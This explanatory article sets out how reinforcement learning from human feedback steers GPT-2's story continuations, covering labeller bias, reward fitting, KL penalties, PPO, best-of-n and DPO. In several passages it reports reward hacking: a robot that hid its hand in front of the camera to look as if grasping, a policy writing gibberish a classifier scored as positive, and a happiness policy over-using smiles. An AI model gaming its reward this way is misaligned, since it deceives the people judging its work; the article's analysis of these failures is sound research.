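# Steering a language model's text continuations with a reward model of expert preferences, and the human biases in that reward

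## What does it mean to steer a model's continuations with expert preferences?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for changing what a language model writes. People read several of the model's texts and choose the one they think best. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and developers train the language model to write text that the reward model scores highly. Developers use RLHF to make text more helpful, give it a particular style and reduce harmful content. The scores reflect the people who made the choices, including their habits and blind spots, which is one reason to ask experts. Researchers in this field use the word "expert" for two rather different groups.

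Continuing a story is one of the simplest tasks on which to see the method at work. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, gave GPT-2, an early language model from the company OpenAI, short passages from books and had it write roughly the next sentence. In one passage, three people walk up to the counter of a police station, where a senior constable is studying some papers. Here are three ways to go on:

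- One of the visitors, Pearl, introduces herself and her friend Mike. (GPT-2 wrote this before any training on human judgements.)
- The constable gets to his feet, smiling, glad that they have come. (GPT-2 wrote this after training on people's choices of the happiest continuation.)
- The constable calls the visitors a racial slur and hits one of them. (This one is invented, but books and web pages contain plenty like it.)

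A pretrained language model has learned only to predict text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the passage and repeats. During training, developers adjust the model to give higher probability to the tokens that followed in a very large collection of documents. Some of those documents are crime novels or forum threads full of abuse. A model that gave violent continuations almost no probability would predict such documents badly, and further training would raise that probability again.

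A model that predicts text better does not necessarily write safer text, because prediction and safety are different goals. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) make the same point about assistants in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, where they distinguish predicting the next token on a web page from following a user's instructions "helpfully and safely". They add that making a model bigger does not in itself make it better at following instructions.

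### Why ask people to choose?

It is hard for developers to write a rule that computes how good a continuation is. A list of banned words would catch the slur in the example, but it would miss a threat made in polite language and penalise a history of segregation that quotes the slur. Rules for qualities such as "happy" or "vivid" are even harder to write.

Researchers faced this problem in robotics before they faced it in text. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. Nobody knows quite how to define success as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a robot trained on a rough definition may satisfy it without doing what the person who wrote it wanted. People can still recognise a well-scrambled egg. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same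 work, a simulated robot learned a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took one person less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward rule by hand, and the resulting backflip looked clumsier. The developers chose this single demonstration themselves, so it shows that comparisons can work better than a handwritten rule, but not how often they do.

Developers also have people write good continuations for the model to imitate. But judging is much easier than writing. In *Lecture 8* of a course on these methods, Lambert argues that people can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they could write it themselves.

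The remaining alternative is to ask labellers (the people who judge the texts) for a score. In early experiments, Ziegler and colleagues (2019) found that people could not make consistent fine distinctions when asked for an absolute number. An earlier version of their labelling task used ratings from 1 to 10, but good labellers used the scale differently, so one person's 6 was another's 8. Scores bunched around values such as 7 and 8, which let lazy labellers pass the quality checks. Scores also drifted during training because labellers adjusted to the changing quality of what they read.

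Labellers can choose between continuations without a scale, but a choice carries less information than a score. When a labeller picks the smiling constable, the choice doesn't show that one of the rejected continuations was plain and the other vile. That difference appears only over many comparisons, because plain continuations sometimes win and vile ones almost never do. The loss seems tolerable, because comparisons were almost as useful as exact scores in the team's tests on synthetic tasks. Some developers have since asked labellers how much better the preferred text is, but according to Lambert, almost everyone still reduces the answer to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

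### The method in four steps

1. **Sample.** The language model writes several continuations of the same passage. Ziegler and colleagues used four, since a labeller who has already read the passage can judge extra options cheaply.
2. **Choose.** A labeller picks the best continuation under written instructions. For the happiness task, the instructions told labellers to consider the mood of the characters, the narrator and the events. They also told labellers to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, however cheerful its attitude. The record of one such choice is a comparison.
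3. **Fit the reward.** The reward model begins as a copy of the language model with a new final layer, which produces one number in place of next-token probabilities. Training on the comparisons raises the number for continuations that labellers chose, relative to the ones they passed over.
4. **Train the policy.** The policy is the language model under training. It writes continuations of many passages, the reward model scores each one, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring text more likely. A penalty for straying too far from a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model, keeps the text readable.

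People are too slow to score every continuation the policy writes during training, so a reward model scores them instead. In the continuation experiments, 5,000 human comparisons were enough to train the reward model, while the policy wrote two million continuations, or 400 for every human choice. The policy therefore learns almost entirely from predictions of what a labeller would have chosen, and it can write kinds of text that no labeller ever saw.

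The labellers' choices also cover only part of what makes a continuation good. Ziegler and colleagues asked them to judge style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

After training, the policy generates text without the reward model. Training changes the probabilities of the model's continuations, whereas a filter inspects finished text and blocks some of it. A successful run makes continuations with the violent constable much less likely, but the model can still produce them.

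### Who does the choosing?

The judge may be the researcher who defined the task. If that researcher decides that "vividly descriptive" means full of physical detail about how a scene looks, sounds or smells, their choices are correct almost by definition.

Researchers rarely have time to label thousands of examples, so they hire contract labellers and train them to judge as the researchers would. For the continuation tasks in the 2019 study, the researchers labelled about 50 example comparisons themselves. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, taught the task to a small group of trusted labellers, who then produced a set of test questions on which several of them agreed. Scale mixed these with the real questions it sent to freelancers, and dropped freelancers who did poorly on the test questions. The freelancers were therefore imitating the trusted labellers, who were imitating the researchers.

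The labellers' choices only loosely matched the authors'. On the happiness task, two authors picked the same continuation out of four 62% of the time, and an author and a labeller did so 44% of the time, compared with 25% for random picks. (The study's main text gives author–labeller agreement as 38%, but its appendix lists that figure as the rate between two labellers.) The estimates come from only 100 questions per task, so they are uncertain by about five percentage points. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the company's summary of the work, says that the labellers' preferences "did not always match our own".

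Screening can improve on this, though it doesn't make the labellers specialists. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors as labellers after testing how well they spotted harmful text and how sensitive they were to the preferences of different demographic groups. Ouyang and colleagues claim only that their model follows the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly these labellers and the researchers, rather than human values in general.

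A professional with domain knowledge, such as a psychiatrist who reads replies to people in distress or a trained writer who compares passages of prose, knows things that the researcher does not. Even the robotics work showed the need for this knowledge. One robot that should have learned to grasp an object instead learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding visual cues that helped the evaluators judge depth. A labeller without medical training may be similarly fooled by a reply about drug doses that is fluent but wrong.

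"Expert preference" has meant both the researcher's choices and the professional's. A researcher's choice sets the target, while a professional's choice is an informed judgement about something outside the labelling task, such as whether a reply would help a patient, and it can be mistaken. The claim that experts give better labels could therefore mean that their labels are closer to what the researcher intended or closer to the truth, and each meaning needs its own evidence.

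### Noise, bias and principled disagreement

Labels can go wrong, or appear to go wrong, in three ways that call for different responses.

**Noise** is labelling error with no consistent direction, so it cancels out as labels accumulate. For example, a tired labeller might mean to choose the smiling constable but click the option next to it. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, reasoning that people slip at a steady rate even when the better option is obvious. The assumption helped training, but they did not measure the actual rate.

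**Bias** is a consistent pull toward something other than the quality the labels should record. When the 2019 team turned to summaries, it told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but said nothing about copying. Labellers could work fastest by picking the summary that copied whole sentences from the article, and OpenAI concluded that they had relied on this shortcut. With more labels from the same people, the reward model would have learned this preference for copying more accurately.

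**Principled disagreement** arises when labellers apply different but defensible standards. Suppose the constable hits a visitor and the narrator clearly condemns it. One labeller rejects the continuation because it is violent, and another chooses it because it is the best crime writing of the four. Neither label is a mistake, but averaging them may give a score that suits neither labeller. Somebody has to decide whose standard the model should follow.

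The usual check on labels, how often two people agree, cannot distinguish slips, differences in judgment and shared bias. Two authors who agree 62% of the time may be making slips, or they may weigh the same faults differently. Ziegler and colleagues attributed much of the difficulty of labelling summaries to weighing defects, since every candidate had some defect and a labeller had to decide which mattered most. They found this hard to do consistently even when they were labelling honestly themselves, and they doubted that averaging more labels would solve it. Bias can even increase agreement, because labellers who all take the same shortcut will tend to choose the same answers.

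### From video games to assistants

Researchers had already studied learning from human ratings and rankings when Christiano and colleagues scaled it up in 2017. They trained software agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots, using feedback from contractors who read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and then compared pairs of video clips, each a second or two long. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of this feedback was enough for most tasks. They wanted a method that non-experts could use, so this early work did not require special knowledge from the people giving feedback.

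Several of the same researchers took part in the 2019 study, which applied the method to text continuation and summarisation. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues applied it to GPT-3, a much larger model, to produce the instruction-following assistant InstructGPT. They added a stage before the four steps, in which labellers wrote good answers for the model to imitate, and they had labellers rank four to nine answers at a time. The task was still similar, because an answer is a continuation of a text that contains an instruction, so the same training applies.

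Developers later moved from this single pipeline to recipes that train many specialist models and merge them into one (Lambert and Timbers, *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, 2026). They now combine preference reward models with other sources of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) names automatic checks of answers in mathematics and code, and rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that a language model scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 also describes training toward the values in a written constitution, with hired workers still contributing "preference selection".

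## How do choices become a reward, and the reward a change in the writing?

A comparison records only which continuation an expert chose, but training uses numerical scores. One formula converts scores into probabilities of being chosen, so that developers can fit the scores to the experts' actual choices. Another determines how much a given score should change the policy.

### From scores to choices

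Suppose that an expert sees four continuations of a passage, and the reward model gives them the scores r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄. In the choice model that Ziegler and colleagues used, the chance that the expert picks continuation i is

P(i) = exp(rᵢ) / [exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + exp(r₃) + exp(r₄)]

Here exp(r) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power r. The exponentials keep every chance above zero, and dividing by their sum makes the chances add up to one. A higher score makes a continuation more likely, but never certain, to win.

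With only two continuations, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r₁) gives

P(1 beats 2) = exp(r₁) / [exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))]

Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model, after a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. The last expression is the logistic function of r₁ − r₂, usually written σ(r₁ − r₂). Two continuations with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 point gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%.

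The exponentials follow from an assumption about how people make mistakes. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) starts from a labeller who perceives each continuation's true score plus a random error, and picks the continuation with the highest total. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell curve with a longer tail on the right), the chance of each choice is exactly the one given above.

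Under this assumption, no set of scores can represent a labeller who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The model also accounts only for random error, so if experts consistently favour longer text, the fitted scores will be higher for longer text.

### Fitting the scores

Developers train the reward model to minimize a number called the loss. For one comparison, the loss is −log P(chosen), where log is the natural logarithm and P(chosen) is the probability the model gave to the expert's choice. The loss is near zero when this probability is close to 1 and grows as the probability falls.

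If the four scores are 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5, their exponentials are 2.72, 1.65, 1 and 0.61, which add up to 5.97. Dividing each by that sum gives chances of 45.5%, 27.6%, 16.7% and 10.2%. The loss is −log 0.455, or 0.79, if the expert picks the first continuation, and 1.79 if the expert picks the third.

Training then adjusts each score in proportion to the error in its chance. When the third continuation is picked, training pushes its score up in proportion to 1 − 0.167, or about 0.83, and pushes the other three down in proportion to their own chances of 0.46, 0.28 and 0.10. A choice that the model already gave a high chance changes the model very little.

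The formula in the 2019 paper is missing the minus sign. It takes the logarithm of the chance given to the chosen continuation, so minimising it as printed would drive that chance toward zero. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) also omits the sign, while *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) includes it. The omission looks like a slip of notation, since the trained models did move toward the text that labellers chose.

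### What the comparisons leave open

Adding 100 to all four scores in the example would not change the predicted choices, because each exponential would be multiplied by exp(100) and that factor would cancel. Comparisons therefore determine only the differences between scores. Rafailov and colleagues prove more generally that adding any amount that depends only on the passage changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy.

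Scores for different passages are therefore not strictly comparable. No expert has chosen between a continuation of a funeral scene and one of a wedding scene, so we can't tell from the data whether a score of 2 for each means that experts would be equally happy with both. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, recommend either setting a convention for the zero point or reading the scores only as rankings.

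Ziegler and colleagues shifted and rescaled the scores so that those for the reference model's continuations had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A score of 2 is therefore two standard deviations above the reference model's average. Stiennon and colleagues instead set the mean score of human-written summaries to 0. The scale matters because the next stage of training weighs the reward against a penalty, and doubling every score would have the same effect as halving the penalty.

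Five thousand comparisons are far too few to teach a network English, let alone the difference between a warm smile and a sarcastic one, so the reward model starts as a copy of the language model, which is already trained on text. A new final layer then turns the numbers that summarise the text into a single score. In the version of GPT-2 used for the continuation tasks, there are 1,280 of these numbers.

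Training only this last layer would be logistic regression, a standard statistical method, on the differences between the two texts' summaries. In practice, as Liu and colleagues explain, developers train the whole network. The network can then memorise a small dataset, so Ziegler and colleagues went through the comparisons only once.

They also tried using one network as both reward model and policy, hoping the reward model would then keep pace with the policy. This failed because the data were so unbalanced, with at most 60,000 comparisons for the reward model and two million continuations for the policy, that the network overfitted the comparisons.

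### A reward with a charge for drifting

Once the reward model is ready, the policy trains on a modified reward:

R(x,y) = r(x,y) − β log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

In this formula, x is the passage and y is the continuation. The reward model's score is r(x,y), the policy gives the continuation probability π(y|x), and the reference model gives it probability ρ(y|x). If the policy makes a continuation ten times as likely as the reference model does, the penalty is β × log 10, or about 2.3β. If the policy makes it less likely, the logarithm is negative, so the term adds slightly to the reward.

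The penalty, averaged over the policy's own continuations, equals β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and the reference model. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, in nats when natural logarithms are used. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 10 nats on the happiness task and 6 on the descriptiveness task. Their continuations were 24 tokens long, so 10 nats is about 0.42 per token. Roughly speaking, the policy gave each token it wrote 1.5 times the probability that the reference model would have given it.

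In text continuation, the penalty keeps the writing varied. Without it, the policy would get the highest reward by always writing the highest-scoring continuation of each passage. The penalty for a text grows as the policy concentrates more of its probability on that text.

It also keeps the policy writing text that the reward model can score reliably. The reward model learned from comparisons between continuations that the reference model wrote, so its scores for very different text are guesses, and some will be too high. A policy that trains on millions of samples has many chances to find those mistakes.

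The penalty for diverging from the reference model also helps keep the text coherent, which labellers were not asked to judge. The reference model gives garbled or irrelevant text a very low probability, so writing it incurs a large penalty.

Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy without the penalty, using a classifier of positive and negative product reviews as the reward. The policy wrote exclamation marks followed by repeated adverbs, which the classifier rated 99.97% positive. They then added a bonus for variety and got different gibberish, so variety alone can't replace the comparison with a model of ordinary prose. But the penalty protects only the qualities that the reference model already has. If that model assigns the same probability to fluent abuse and fluent kindness, the penalty doesn't favour either.

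### Proximal policy optimisation

Developers can't adjust the policy by ordinary calculus alone. The software picks tokens at random, so there is no smooth path from the policy's weights to the score of the finished text. They use reinforcement learning instead, usually an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). On the continuation tasks, one round went roughly like this:

1. The policy writes 1,024 continuations.
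2. The reward model scores each one, and the software subtracts the charge for drifting.
3. A value function, which is a learned estimate of the reward to expect given the text so far, provides a baseline. The amount by which the result beats the baseline is the advantage.
4. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. It goes over the batch four times and then discards it.

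Two million continuations are enough for about 1,950 such rounds. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, generating new text takes 60% of the compute in methods like this one.

Training needs a baseline because the reward model scores only complete texts. A continuation with a dull opening and a wonderful last phrase gets a single score, and the value function, which provides the baseline, helps to work out which tokens raised or lowered that score. Stiennon and colleagues used a separate network for the value function because, when it shared weights with the policy, its updates could damage the policy early in training.

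"Proximal" refers to a limit on how much the policy can gain from one batch. If the limit is 20% and a token had a probability of 0.10 when the policy generated the batch, raising that probability above 0.12 brings no further gain. Unlike the KL penalty, this limit compares the policy only with its own recent version, so many small updates could still move it far from the reference model.

Some newer algorithms save memory by dropping the value function. In one that Zeng and colleagues describe, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, the policy writes several continuations of the same passage, and the baseline for each is the average score of the others. If the scores are 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5, subtracting each one's baseline gives advantages of 1, 0.33, −0.33 and −1. Zeng and colleagues also cite an argument that language-model training is stable enough not to need PPO's limits on large policy updates.

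Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) subtracts the group's average from each score and then divides by the group's standard deviation. Because of the division, scores of 0.01, 0.005, 0 and −0.005 would give the same advantages as before, so a difference that an expert could barely detect would push the policy as hard as an obvious one.

Developers must also choose β. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different distances from the reference model, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore set a target distance and let a controller adjust β:

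error = (current KL − target KL) / target KL, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = old β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

With a target of 10 nats and a current distance of 11, the error is 0.1 and β rises by 1%. At a distance of 15 nats the error would be 0.5, but the limit cuts it to 0.2, so β rises by 2%, the largest change the controller can make in one step. After about 35 such steps, β doubles.

### The policy that training aims for

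The best possible policy for this objective has an exact formula. The derivation, which Rafailov and colleagues give in full, takes only a few lines. For a given passage x, training tries to maximise the average, over the policy's own continuations, of

r(x,y) − β log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

The score r can be rewritten as β log exp(r/β). Combining the logarithms turns the expression into

−β log[π(y|x) / (ρ(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β))]

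The denominator is almost a set of probabilities, except that it doesn't add up to one. Let Z(x) be its sum over all possible continuations, and define

q(y|x) = ρ(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The objective is then β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of π from q. Z(x) does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when π equals q, so the best policy is q. Its probability for each continuation is the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one.

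Suppose the earlier police-station passage had only three possible continuations. In the first, the constable ignores the visitors. This continuation has a probability of 0.6 under the reference model and a reward of −1. In the second, Pearl introduces herself (probability 0.3, reward 0). In the third, the constable gets up and smiles (probability 0.1, reward 2).

With β = 1, the three products are 0.6 × exp(−1) = 0.22, 0.3 × exp(0) = 0.30 and 0.1 × exp(2) = 0.74. They add up to 1.26, so the new probabilities are about 0.18, 0.24 and 0.59. With β = 0.5, the exponents double and the probabilities become about 0.01, 0.05 and 0.93. Halving the penalty therefore raises the policy's chance of writing the smiling constable from about 59% to about 93%.

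When β = 1, the formula's policy scores higher than either extreme. It earns a reward of 1.00 and incurs a penalty of 0.77, for a total of 0.23. A policy that always wrote the smiling constable would earn 2 but incur a penalty of log 10, or 2.30, for a total of −0.30. Leaving the reference model unchanged would incur no penalty but earn −0.40.

Under this formula, training makes violent continuations rarer but not impossible, because it multiplies their probability by exp(r/β), which is never zero. Text that the reference model gives zero probability stays impossible, however high its reward. Because the reward is in the exponent, a consistent error in the scores changes the odds exponentially.

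Nobody can compute q directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible continuation. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are more than 10¹¹² possible continuations of 24 tokens. PPO only approaches q. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimum for a known reward, and their policies were still well short of it after two million continuations, though longer training closed most of the gap.

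### Picking from several samples

Developers can also use a reward model without changing the language model's weights. The simplest way is best-of-n sampling, in which the reference model writes n continuations and the software keeps the one with the highest score.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, work out the resulting probabilities exactly. A continuation wins if it is among the n samples and none of them scores higher. In the police-station example with n = 4, the constable ignores the visitors only if he does so in all four samples, which has a probability of 0.6⁴, or 0.13. Pearl's introduction wins with a probability of 0.9⁴ − 0.6⁴, or 0.53, and the smiling constable wins with the remaining probability of 0.34.

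Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so the smiling constable would win just as often with a reward of 0.1 as with a reward of 2. This helps when the size of the scores means little, but it is a disadvantage when one continuation is far worse than the rest.

A related method, rejection sampling, draws samples until one passes a test, such as scoring at or above a threshold. Ziegler and colleagues used it so that each continuation they showed to labellers contained a full stop between its 16th and 24th tokens. If the test is instead a reward of at least 0, Pearl's introduction in the example has a probability of 0.75 and the smiling constable 0.25, and a passing sample takes 2.5 draws on average.

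The table compares the methods on this example. Distance is the KL divergence from the reference model.

| Method | Ignores them | Pearl speaks | Smiles | Average reward | Distance (nats) | Samples per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.40 | 0 | 1 |
| Optimal policy, β = 1 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 1 |
| Optimal policy, β = 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 1.86 | 1.95 | 1 |
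| Best of 4 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 4 |
| Best of 16 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 1.63 | 1.62 | 16 |
| Reject below 0 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 2.5 |

Rejection is the least efficient method here. It moves further from the reference model than the optimal policy with β = 1 and gets half the reward, because it treats everything above the threshold as equally good. It guarantees that no text below the threshold is output, which may matter more for safety. But using one threshold for all passages assumes that scores are comparable across passages, which the comparisons do not establish. Best-of-n avoids this problem because it ranks only continuations of the same passage.

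Beirami and colleagues show that best-of-n beats the reference model, according to the reward, at most n/(n + 1) of the time. This limit is 80% for n = 4 and 94% for n = 16. If we draw one extra sample from the reference model, the best of the n + 1 samples is equally likely to be any of them, so the probability that it is among the original n is n/(n + 1).

They also correct a common formula for its distance from the reference model, log n − (n − 1)/n. Researchers had often treated this formula as exact, but it is only an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely outputs, the true distance never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. For long texts, each of which is improbable, the formula is close to correct if n is not too large.

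The bound on distance from the reference model grows slowly with the number of samples. Best-of-1,000 can reach at most 5.9 nats, slightly less than the 6 that Ziegler and colleagues set for descriptiveness. Their 10 nats for happiness would take about 60,000 samples for every continuation. Distance is undesirable in itself, so staying close to the reference model is not a drawback if the reward is already high. Beirami and colleagues cite several experiments in which best-of-n won more often than reinforcement learning did at the same distance.

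The more samples the software searches, the more likely it is to find one that the reward model overrates, so quality can fall again if n is too large. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that best-of-n achieves the best possible win rate if developers tune n well and the reward model ranks typical pairs of samples accurately. They propose a variant that also penalises samples that are improbable under the reference model, and prove that its performance does not decline as n grows.

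The practical objection to best-of-16 is that every continuation takes sixteen times as much compute to write for as long as people use the model, whereas training takes a lot of compute only once.

### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, uses the comparisons to train the policy directly. It works by reading the optimal-policy formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

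r(x,y) = β log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Any policy is thus the best policy for some reward, and this equation gives that reward. Z(x) is still impossible to compute, but it depends only on the passage, and comparisons depend only on differences between scores. In the difference between a chosen continuation and a rejected one, Z(x) cancels. Putting that difference into the Bradley-Terry model gives the DPO loss for one comparison:

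−log σ(β log[π(chosen|x) / ρ(chosen|x)] − β log[π(rejected|x) / ρ(rejected|x)])

A developer can compute every term from two language models. Training does not require fitting a reward model, using a value function, or generating new text.

At the start, the policy and the reference model are identical, so the loss for every comparison is log 2, or about 0.69. If β is 0.1, a common setting, and training doubles the probability of the chosen continuation and halves that of the rejected one, the predicted chance of the expert's choice rises only from 50% to 53%. To reach 73%, the odds between the two continuations must shift by a factor of about 22,000. In long texts, modest changes in the probabilities of many tokens can produce a shift that large.

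Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on a task close to the original one. They had GPT-2 write four continuations for each of 25,000 film-review openings, which were two to eight tokens long, and used a sentiment classifier to determine which continuations were preferred. At every distance from the reference model, the DPO policy earned a higher reward than the PPO policy, even when PPO could use the classifier's scores directly. Both methods have the same objective, so DPO optimized it better. However, the classifier's preferences are always consistent, so the test provides little evidence of how well DPO works when experts are inconsistent.

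The two approaches may not always be equivalent. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, examine cases where the reference model strongly favours the text that people rejected. In the police-station example with β = 2, the optimal policy still has the constable ignore the visitors 39% of the time and smile only 29% of the time, although smiling has a much higher reward. Yang and colleagues argue that DPO can get stuck while the model still favours the rejected text, because its loss falls as the chosen text becomes relatively more likely, and its updates weaken before the chosen text becomes the more likely of the two.

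Part of this problem comes from the objective that DPO shares with PPO on a reward model, since both methods have the same targets of 39% and 29%. With unlimited data that fit the Bradley-Terry model, the policy given by the optimal-policy formula also minimizes DPO's loss. The criticism therefore applies more to real training runs, which stop early and use limited data, than to the algebra.

DPO also gives up a reward model's ability to score continuations of passages that no expert has labelled, and to score whatever the policy is writing now. Ordinary DPO learns only from a fixed set of pairs, which become less representative of the policy's writing as the policy changes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a compromise, online DPO, which generates fresh pairs during training but keeps the simpler loss.

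*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) reports that iterative DPO consistently won more often than DPO with fixed data. The iterative version first fits a separate preference model to the human comparisons, which is close to bringing back the reward model.

### When to collect the labels

The same difficulty arises for the reward model. If it learns only from the reference model's writing, its scores may become unreliable as the policy develops a new style. Developers can collect labels in three ways, which handle this problem differently.

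In offline collection, people compare only continuations that the reference model wrote, and developers fit the reward model once. PPO still generates new text throughout training, but nobody labels it.

In online collection, people compare the policy's current writing while training runs. Ziegler and colleagues fitted the reward model before training began and then refitted it 19 times, starting each time from the reference model's weights and using all the labels collected so far. They collected labels faster at the beginning, gathering three quarters of those planned for the training period by its halfway point. If labellers fell behind this schedule, training paused.

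Online collection mattered for summarisation but made little difference to the style of continuations. It was also hard to run, because a bug in the labelling system, the reward model or the policy training could stop all three. Quality control was slower than training, so the reward model might learn from a careless labeller's choices before the team identified that person.

Ziegler and colleagues concluded that batched collection would be a better compromise. Developers collect a batch of comparisons, fit the reward model, and train the policy with the reward model fixed. They then collect comparisons of the new policy's writing and repeat the process. Labels still follow the policy as it changes, but developers have time to check them before training on them. The extra time matters particularly for experts, who may need days to read carefully.

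Stiennon and colleagues used this approach for summaries, alternating between collecting large batches of labels and new rounds of training. They call it "offline", although their labellers compared text from updated policies as well as the starting model.

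## What happened when continuations were first trained this way?

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train GPT-2 to continue passages from books in two styles, "positive and happy" and "vividly descriptive". They combined this large pretrained model with a reward learned from people's choices. Many earlier researchers who used reinforcement learning on text had computed the reward with a formula, such as one measuring the word overlap between a machine translation and a human one.

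### The two style tasks

The team used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that had learned from web pages. They first trained it further on BookCorpus, a collection of books, so that it would continue stories the way a book would. They also lowered its sampling temperature to 0.7, which favours likely tokens, so a token that was twice as likely as another becomes 2.7 times as likely.

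Passages were 32 to 64 tokens long, and continuations were 24 tokens long. The software cut each continuation at the first full stop at or after the 16th token, so labellers usually compared texts of one to three short sentences. During policy training, a continuation with no full stop near the end received a fixed reward of −1, one standard deviation below the starting model's average.

For the descriptive style, labellers counted only physical details, not abstract facts. In one passage, a character called Ailia asks whether it is safe to travel and looks behind her to check that nobody is following. Before training on human choices, the model wrote that there was no sign of anyone, and had a companion answer that it was safe enough. After training, it wrote that Kaya crouched low in the moonlight, wide-eyed and tense. The second version is easier to picture, but it doesn't answer Ailia's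 question, and it names a character who isn't in the passage.

### What the labellers preferred

To compare two models, the team showed labellers four continuations of each of 1,024 new passages, two from each model. Three labellers each picked the best continuation, and the majority decided which model won the passage. The table shows how often the policy trained on 5,000 offline comparisons won.

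| Opponent | Happy | Descriptive |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training on choices | 88% | 86% |
| Policy trained on a review classifier | 77% | not compared |
| Policy trained on 20,000 comparisons | 48% | 47% |
| Policy trained on 5,000 online comparisons | 50% | 48% |

The review classifier, a small network trained on product reviews, transferred badly to stories. It is a fair alternative to compare with human labels because developers could use it as a reward without asking anyone about stories. In one tense scene, Ailia rises to her feet in front of a man called Gunnar. The policy trained on the classifier had someone announce that they loved the whole room and were going to enjoy it, which sounds like a hotel review. The policy trained on human choices gave Gunnar a smile and contented blue eyes, which is unsubtle but fits a story.

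Quadrupling the number of comparisons to 20,000 made almost no difference. With 1,024 passages, chance moves an even split by about 1.6 percentage points, so the small advantage of the policies trained on more comparisons could be luck. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that the style tasks needed few labels because language models learn to recognise sentiment from very few examples. If GPT-2 could already distinguish happy text from sad text, the labels only had to show which of the two to reward.

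The large wins also need careful interpretation, because a majority vote exaggerates a preference. If each labeller independently chose the trained policy 78% of the time, a majority of three would choose it 88% of the time. Labellers were also choosing the happiest or most descriptive continuation, so the percentages measure style rather than whether the continuation was good as part of the story.

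The paper prints nine continuations from the happiness policy, three for each of three randomly drawn passages. Seven of them mention a smile, compared with two of nine from the classifier policy and none of nine from the model before training. Nine samples are too few for an exact rate, but the happiness policy seems to have learned that mentioning a smile is a reliable way to earn reward.

OpenAI states that the 88% and 86% figures come from "the same human labelers" whose choices trained the models. If labellers skim the text and choose continuations that mention smiles, the reward model learns to score smiles highly, the policy writes them, and the same labellers approve. Ziegler and colleagues call this kind of evaluation "perilous" for that reason, and printed samples so that readers could judge for themselves. Kumar and Garrabrant argue more generally in *Thoughts on Human Models*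 that when a system models human judgement, that judgement becomes a less independent check on what the system produces.

The samples read as happier, so the style probably did change. The size of the change is less certain, especially since the labellers often disagreed with the authors about which continuation was happiest. A better test would have used judges who had no part in the training, and asked some of them about coherence.

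These results come from few training runs. Ziegler and colleagues left error bars off their chart of results because they had no estimate of the variation between training runs, which they considered the largest source of variation. One descriptive policy, trained on 2,500 comparisons, did badly, and they attributed this to randomness in the reinforcement learning. They may be right, but other runs could also have done well by chance.

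For *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), Hugging Face researchers rewrote the training code and obtained learning curves nearly identical to OpenAI's on both style tasks, although part of the original data was missing and they had to substitute similar text. The curves track scores during training, so this confirms that the optimisation works but doesn't show whether new readers would prefer the result.

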